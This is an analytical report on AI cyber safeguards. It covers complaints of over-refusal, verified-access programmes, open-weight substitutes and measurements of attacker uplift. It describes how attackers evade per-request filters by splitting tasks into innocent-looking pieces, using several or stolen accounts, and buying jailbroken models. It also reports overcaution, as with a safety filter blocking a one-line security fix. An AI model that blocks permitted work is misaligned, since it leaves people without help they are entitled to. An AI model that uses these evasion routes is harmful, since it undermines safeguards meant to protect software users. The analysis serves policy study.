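In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the same incident to argue that strict filters harm defenders more than attackers. Bianco, who writes for Cisco's threat research group, Talos, defines the safety penalty as the friction when safeguards built for the general public obstruct legitimate security work. Analysts must go back to working by hand each time a model refuses, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Bianco says that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, and that most organisations lack the expertise to switch on short notice.

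Bianco doesn't report how often models refused Talos's own analysts or how much time those analysts lost, but advises security teams to track their models' refusal rates, which would be a good way to get that evidence.

*Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), published on the Russian site SecurityLab, summarises a TechCrunch report of July 23, 2026. In that report, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, said it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. A suspected vulnerability may be impossible to reach in practice, or may depend on a rare configuration. Testers therefore carry out a controlled attack to decide how urgent a repair is, then repeat it to check that the patch works.

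That is a strong argument that exploit development has defensive value, but it doesn't show that a provider should give strangers the same help. A tester like Anley would normally have the owner's permission, but strangers may not.

Chris Thompson, who heads the security company RemoteThreat, said that the restrictions push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open-weight models such as the GLM family. An employee of a company that makes smartphone components said that a model stops working as soon as it detects a security task. But people also choose open-weight models for confidentiality. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, which trades in exploits, said that colleagues use commercial models mainly for reverse engineering and look for flaws with local models to keep the material in-house. An unpublished vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars, so they would have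 reason to use local models even if commercial ones had no filters.

Some researchers in Antipov's account don't consider the filters a serious obstacle, because they find the vulnerabilities themselves and use AI only for preparatory work, such as explaining unfamiliar code or writing small tools. Their experience fits the view that safeguards on single requests hold back skilled people least, whether defenders or attackers.

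Many of these witnesses have a commercial interest. Cisco, NCC Group and RemoteThreat sell security products or services. TechTarget also quotes executives at ExtraHop, a threat detection company, who want defenders to be able to switch models freely, and describes an alliance of 15 security vendors that promotes products designed for this. Complaints about one provider's refusals help sell such products. But the people who sell security work also do the most of it, so they would be the first to notice a filter that obstructed it. Their accounts are good evidence that over-refusal happens, but not of how common it is.

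In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), a senior product engineer from outside the security industry describes asking Claude Code to look for simple security improvements in the engineer's own product. Claude Code found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it while it was making the repair. Fixing an already identified vulnerability is benign under Anthropic's rules, so this too was probably a mistake.

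The engineer had been blocked before, when trying to learn whether published proofs of concept could be adapted to work against the company's own services. An owner has a good reason to ask this, but an attacker might ask the same thing about the same software. A better classifier could prevent the later block, but the earlier ones would be much harder to avoid.

### A block as a hint that the code has a flaw

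CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published in October 2026, observes that a block meant to keep a model from helping attackers can itself be a sign of a problem in the code. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, calls this guardrail-based vulnerability discovery and suggests that defenders can interpret and act on such blocks.

This could happen with a system like Anthropic's. The probe and the classifier respond to more than the user's wording, so something in the code may trigger a block. A maintainer who gets an unexpected block on an ordinary request might want to have a person review that part of the program.

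A block is only weak evidence of a flaw, though. With a wide safety margin, many blocks will have nothing to do with a real flaw, and when there is one, the maintainer still has to find it. Reducing false alarms would make each remaining block stronger evidence. That would help attackers as well as defenders, although an attacker would learn only that a flaw may exist and would still have to do most of the work of developing an exploit.

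### The providers' reply

Anthropic says it knew the false alarms would frustrate users and accepted them "in the interest of making the model's other capabilities widely available". Without a strict filter, the company might have withheld the whole model from the public, including its ordinary programming abilities.

This is a good argument for most users. They got a better model, and most of their sessions never triggered the filter. When Fable 5 passed a request to Opus 4.8, the user still got an answer from what had been Anthropic's best widely available model. That user lost little except time compared with a world in which Fable 5 stayed private. Developers who hadn't opted in to rerouting lost more, because they got no answer when the filter triggered.

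The argument is weaker for defenders, who lose the most from stricter screening. Linder and colleagues point out that a model's benefits to defenders add up over many people and requests, while the serious risk comes mainly from a few capable attackers. A small fraction of attacks also does a disproportionate share of the harm. That can justify a very cautious filter, because a single missed attack might do more damage than thousands of wrong blocks. But the losses from those blocks are spread over many defenders and are easy to overlook, since nobody reports that a maintainer didn't get around to fixing a flaw.

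How much harm the filter prevents depends on what a blocked attacker does next. An attacker who wants a difficult exploit may have no good substitute for Fable 5, so the block is valuable. But one who wants a crash explained can use Opus 4.8 or run an open-weight model on their own computer, so H in the formula is close to zero for that request and no plausible value of p makes the block worthwhile. A margin wide enough to catch the ordinary parts of a split attack would therefore cause the most false alarms on requests where blocking prevents the least harm.

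Anthropic's reply also doesn't justify any particular breadth of screening. The company told Axios in June that it was being more conservative at first and was working to improve the safeguards. Within six months it had cut cyber blocks substantially, and it said the filters were as robust as before. If that is right, many of the early false alarms could have been avoided with more work on the classifier. Users put up with them in exchange for getting Fable 5 in June instead of waiting for that work.

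## Positions on how much request screening can be relied on

Blocking legitimate requests by mistake is easier to justify if a filter stops many attacks, and experts disagree about how many it stops. Some value screening as one layer in a larger defence. Others think it mostly hinders defenders, or that providers should focus less on the request and more on who sends it. These views can overlap. Anthropic, for example, runs a strict filter but relaxes it for people it has vetted.

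### Screening as one layer among several

Anthropic describes its classifiers as one part of a broader set of safeguards. Such a filter can be worth having even if it misses some pieces of a split task, provided it slows the attacker down and gives the other safeguards more chances to detect the attack.

OpenAI also takes a layered approach. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) paired better baseline safeguards for all users with a trial of wider access for defenders, and the company later promised "safeguards that rise with capability".

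Splitting a task seems to make it harder to carry out. Many of the split programs in the experiment by Sun and colleagues failed, and the hackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign had to build software to manage the pieces and were still caught.

But extra layers help only if they fail on different requests. If three checks each miss 10% of harmful requests and the misses are independent, one harmful request in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1³). The misses aren't independent when an attacker asks a plain debugging question, because the model's training, the probe and the classifier all depend on the same innocent content and will probably all let it through. A fourth check of the same kind would hardly help, but one that used the account's history or the user's identity might. For split tasks, the case for layers therefore depends mostly on layers other than single-request filters.

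### Screening as a burden on defenders

Katie Moussouris of Luta Security argues that taking away a model's ability to find and fix flaws also makes it worse for defence, and that attackers will have other models anyway. An essay on the blog Schneier on Security predicts that guardrails will fail in the long term because of smaller, cheaper open-source models, including ones that people can run on their own computers.

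The claim that offensive work and ordinary coding share the same tasks is well supported for the early steps, such as tracing a crash. It is much weaker for the later ones, because the maintainer of an image library never needs code that takes control of someone's photo viewer. A provider could refuse to write finished exploits without hindering that maintainer, although it would hinder professional security testers.

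So Moussouris's argument works best against a wide safety margin, which catches debugging and repairs. It gives less reason to drop the filter altogether.

### Deciding by who the user is

Security testers and criminals can make the same request for an exploit. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was moving away from restricting what its models do and towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. The company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

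Anthropic's threat researchers expect that as more attackers adopt the same AI techniques, it will become harder to judge how dangerous someone is from what they ask a model to do.

Verification depends on providers recognising honest people from their documents, and on those people doing only what they are authorised to do. Neither is certain, because attackers steal accounts and a real company can exceed what its client agreed to. Requiring paperwork also favours established firms over talented volunteers who have no certificates.

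### How the two programmes work now

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is now part of Daybreak, the company's range of security products. The table compares Trusted Access with Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, based on each company's description of its own program.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tier open to individuals | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue, from age 18 |
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, validating vulnerabilities | Much the same, plus checking that patches work |
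| Models with fewer blocks in that tier | Recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, including Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| Tier for organisations only | Red Team Access: penetration testing and exploit development | Daybreak Red: authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research |
| Most restricted access | Specialized Access, for testing critical systems; up to 25 people | GPT-6 Cyber, which needs a separate approval |
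| Forbidden in every tier | Extortion, denial of service, mass destruction of data, any request with a stated malicious intent | Work without the owner's permission, or beyond it |

Anthropic and OpenAI treat individuals differently. An independent researcher with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2, the version of Anthropic's best public model made for this kind of work. With Daybreak Blue, the same researcher gets fewer refusals only from OpenAI's less advanced models. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organisation has Red approval and has switched it on.

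Anthropic also tries to keep approved accounts from being stolen. Defense Access requires a second login step and new access keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026, it will no longer allow long-lived keys. Organisations that want Red Team Access must also have background checks, devices they control and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic asks them to attest to these measures, so it relies partly on their word.

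A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still qualify for Red Team Access. It needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews. OpenAI says even a commercial contract doesn't guarantee access.

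Both programmes cover internal work by default. Anthropic lets firms apply separately to serve clients, while OpenAI does not let firms extend access to customers and refers them to a partner programme. Anthropic also requires records of what enrolled users do, unless their organisation is exempt.

### Complaints of inconsistent results

A security practitioner writing for AppSec Santa (2026) had work blocked by Claude in the morning and received Anthropic's approval the same afternoon. The practitioner describes the system as "capability-blind at first contact" and "identity-aware after verification". The practitioner was just as trustworthy in the morning, and only Anthropic's information had changed, which is how a programme like this is supposed to work. Approval within hours is convenient, though it may also mean that the check was light.

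Blocks that continue after a user is approved are harder to defend. Anthropic warns verified users that they may still get refusals on work their tier allows. OpenAI says some safeguards can apply even with Daybreak Red, and asks users to report blocked requests that are clearly defensive.

Some of the confusion probably comes from settings. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off until the user or the software turns them on for a request. At Anthropic, an administrator usually has to give a team access first. Two colleagues at an approved company can therefore send the same request and get different answers.

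### What unverified users can still get in pieces

Anthropic and OpenAI don't require proof of identity for help with debugging. Anthropic lets everyone use its general models to review code, patch known issues and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. OpenAI's standard access also includes code review and patching. Most of the maintainer's five requests about the image library fit within these limits. The likely exception is the request for a file that reproduces the fault, since several commercial models refuse to write proofs of concept.

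A provider also can't easily check the "your own source code" condition. The image library is open source, so an attacker can download a copy and present it exactly as the maintainer would.

Verification determines who may ask for a whole exploit. If an unverified person never asks for one, the provider still has to judge their requests with the same filters and monitoring as before.

Verified access can still help indirectly. Once security professionals can get verified, a provider can be stricter with everyone else, and verified testers have no reason to disguise their requests. But the provider can't be as strict about ordinary debugging without asking nearly every programmer for identification. That would shut out many of the people a coding assistant is for, and attackers could still use stolen accounts.

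### The argument from substitutes

If an attacker can do a job just as well with an open-weight model, a guarded model's refusal prevents very little. The uplift formula from the earlier experiments can measure this effect, with the best open model as the baseline. Suppose a guarded model would complete 75% of a set of tasks without its filter. Even a perfect filter would prevent at most 5 percentage points of success if the open model completes 70% of the tasks, but up to 70 points if it completes 5%.

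The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covers tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder reports that the open models AISI tested cost much less to run than closed models of similar cyber ability.

An open model is already good enough for one important kind of exploit work. Software developers often publish the source code of a security fix before the corrected program reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM 5.3 used such fixes to build working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as a controlled test in which the model worked autonomously. A filter on Claude or GPT does not stop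 an attacker who uses an open model this way.

Recent attacks support the same conclusion. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, discusses attackers who use "agentic offensive frameworks", software made for authorised testing that lets AI agents carry out an attack. Martin reports that the agency named Artex as the main framework at the time, and that Artex was reportedly used in an October break-in at the European Commission. Attackers combine such frameworks with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers.

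The resellers are a sign that open models aren't a complete substitute. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) likewise reports that underground markets sell jailbroken models. Some criminals evidently pay for a model that its developer tries to restrict, perhaps because it is better or because using it is easier than running their own.

The agency's evidence also comes from attacks that somebody noticed. It says the frameworks are currently noisy and easy to detect, so its account may leave out quieter attackers who use different tools. Even for the attacks it saw, it credits the frameworks with "an uplift in capability" because they work faster and search more thoroughly than a person working without them.

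### How far behind open models are

How much a filter can prevent depends on the gap between open and closed models, which researchers usually express as a delay.

| Source | What it compares | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| AISI | Cyber ability | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
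| Barry | Cyber ability, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The general figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures the gap from the first day a public closed model reached the same score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cyber gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an index made by the research group Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported the result on October 23. The best open model for cyber work was then about as good as the best closed ones had been in March or April, before Fable 5 came out.

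A model can be slightly behind in general ability but much further behind in hacking. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out. But *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall in the UK and US government assessment, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. Lawfare describes a similar pattern with the earlier Kimi 2.5, which was competitive on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

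Moussouris predicted in June that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos within months. This has happened for general ability, where Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of Fable 5.1, but it had not happened for cyber work by October. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out after Barry's comparison, so the cyber gap may be smaller now.

### Tasks for which the argument fails

The argument from substitutes fails when only the newest closed models can carry out the attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a recent example, using a simulated network with fairly strong security and no deliberate way in. With their cyber safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An open model half a year behind the newest closed models would probably fail too.

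The same should apply to flaws that weaker models can't find, and to exploits that need a long chain of difficult steps. A filter on these tasks can give defenders several months to find and repair the flaws themselves, so a block on the strongest model is most useful just after its release. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

Model size also matters. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow over AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Moonshot places Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, which is far too big to run on an ordinary computer. An attacker can rent access to a model this large, but another company may then have a record of the requests.

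The argument also assumes that an attacker uses either the open model or the guarded one, but an attacker can combine them, as Jones and colleagues did in their experiments. Better open models would make it easier to plan how to split up a task, so they can help an attacker get more from the guarded model on very hard tasks, even as they replace it on easier ones.

### Two different safety claims

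A developer that calls a model's cyber safeguards strong may mean that the filter blocks the requests on its list of dangerous uses, or that the released model gives attackers no significant uplift. Evidence for one of these claims is not enough to establish the other.

| | The filter blocks listed requests | The released model gives no significant uplift |
|---|---|---|
| What to test | Requests from each listed category, including reworded ones the developer didn't train on | Attempts to exploit real flaws by any means, including split requests and several accounts |
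| What to count | The share blocked, and the share of legitimate work blocked by mistake | Working exploits, compared with those from similar attackers without the model |
| Comparison needed | None | The best current open-weight models and ordinary security tools |
| What makes it out of date | New ways to evade the filter | New evasions, better open models, and better tools for planning a split |

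Anthropic's ExploitBench runs and its later test of harmful cyber requests are good evidence for its claim about listed requests. Anthropic also claims that Fable 5 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8. This holds only if every way of getting a better exploit from Fable 5 includes a request that the filter catches. Decomposition is an attempt to get one using only ordinary coding requests that the filter doesn't catch.

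Suppose a filter blocks all 1,000 requests in a test of listed uses. Skilled attackers who may use the released model however they like then build working exploits for 30 of 100 real flaws, while equally skilled attackers with only open models and ordinary tools do so for 10. The model still gives 20 percentage points of uplift, even though the filter passed its test.

A request can also get past a filter even though the answers give an attacker little or nothing new, as happened with Fable 5's filter in Amazon's test.

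Showing that uplift is close to zero also takes a large experiment. If both groups in the example had succeeded with 10 of 100 flaws, the true difference could still be as much as about 8 percentage points in either direction, assuming the attempts were independent. A developer would have to state beforehand how much uplift it considers significant and test enough flaws to rule that much out. The experiment would also have to include both experts and less skilled people, because a model that doesn't help an expert may greatly help a competent programmer who has never written an exploit.
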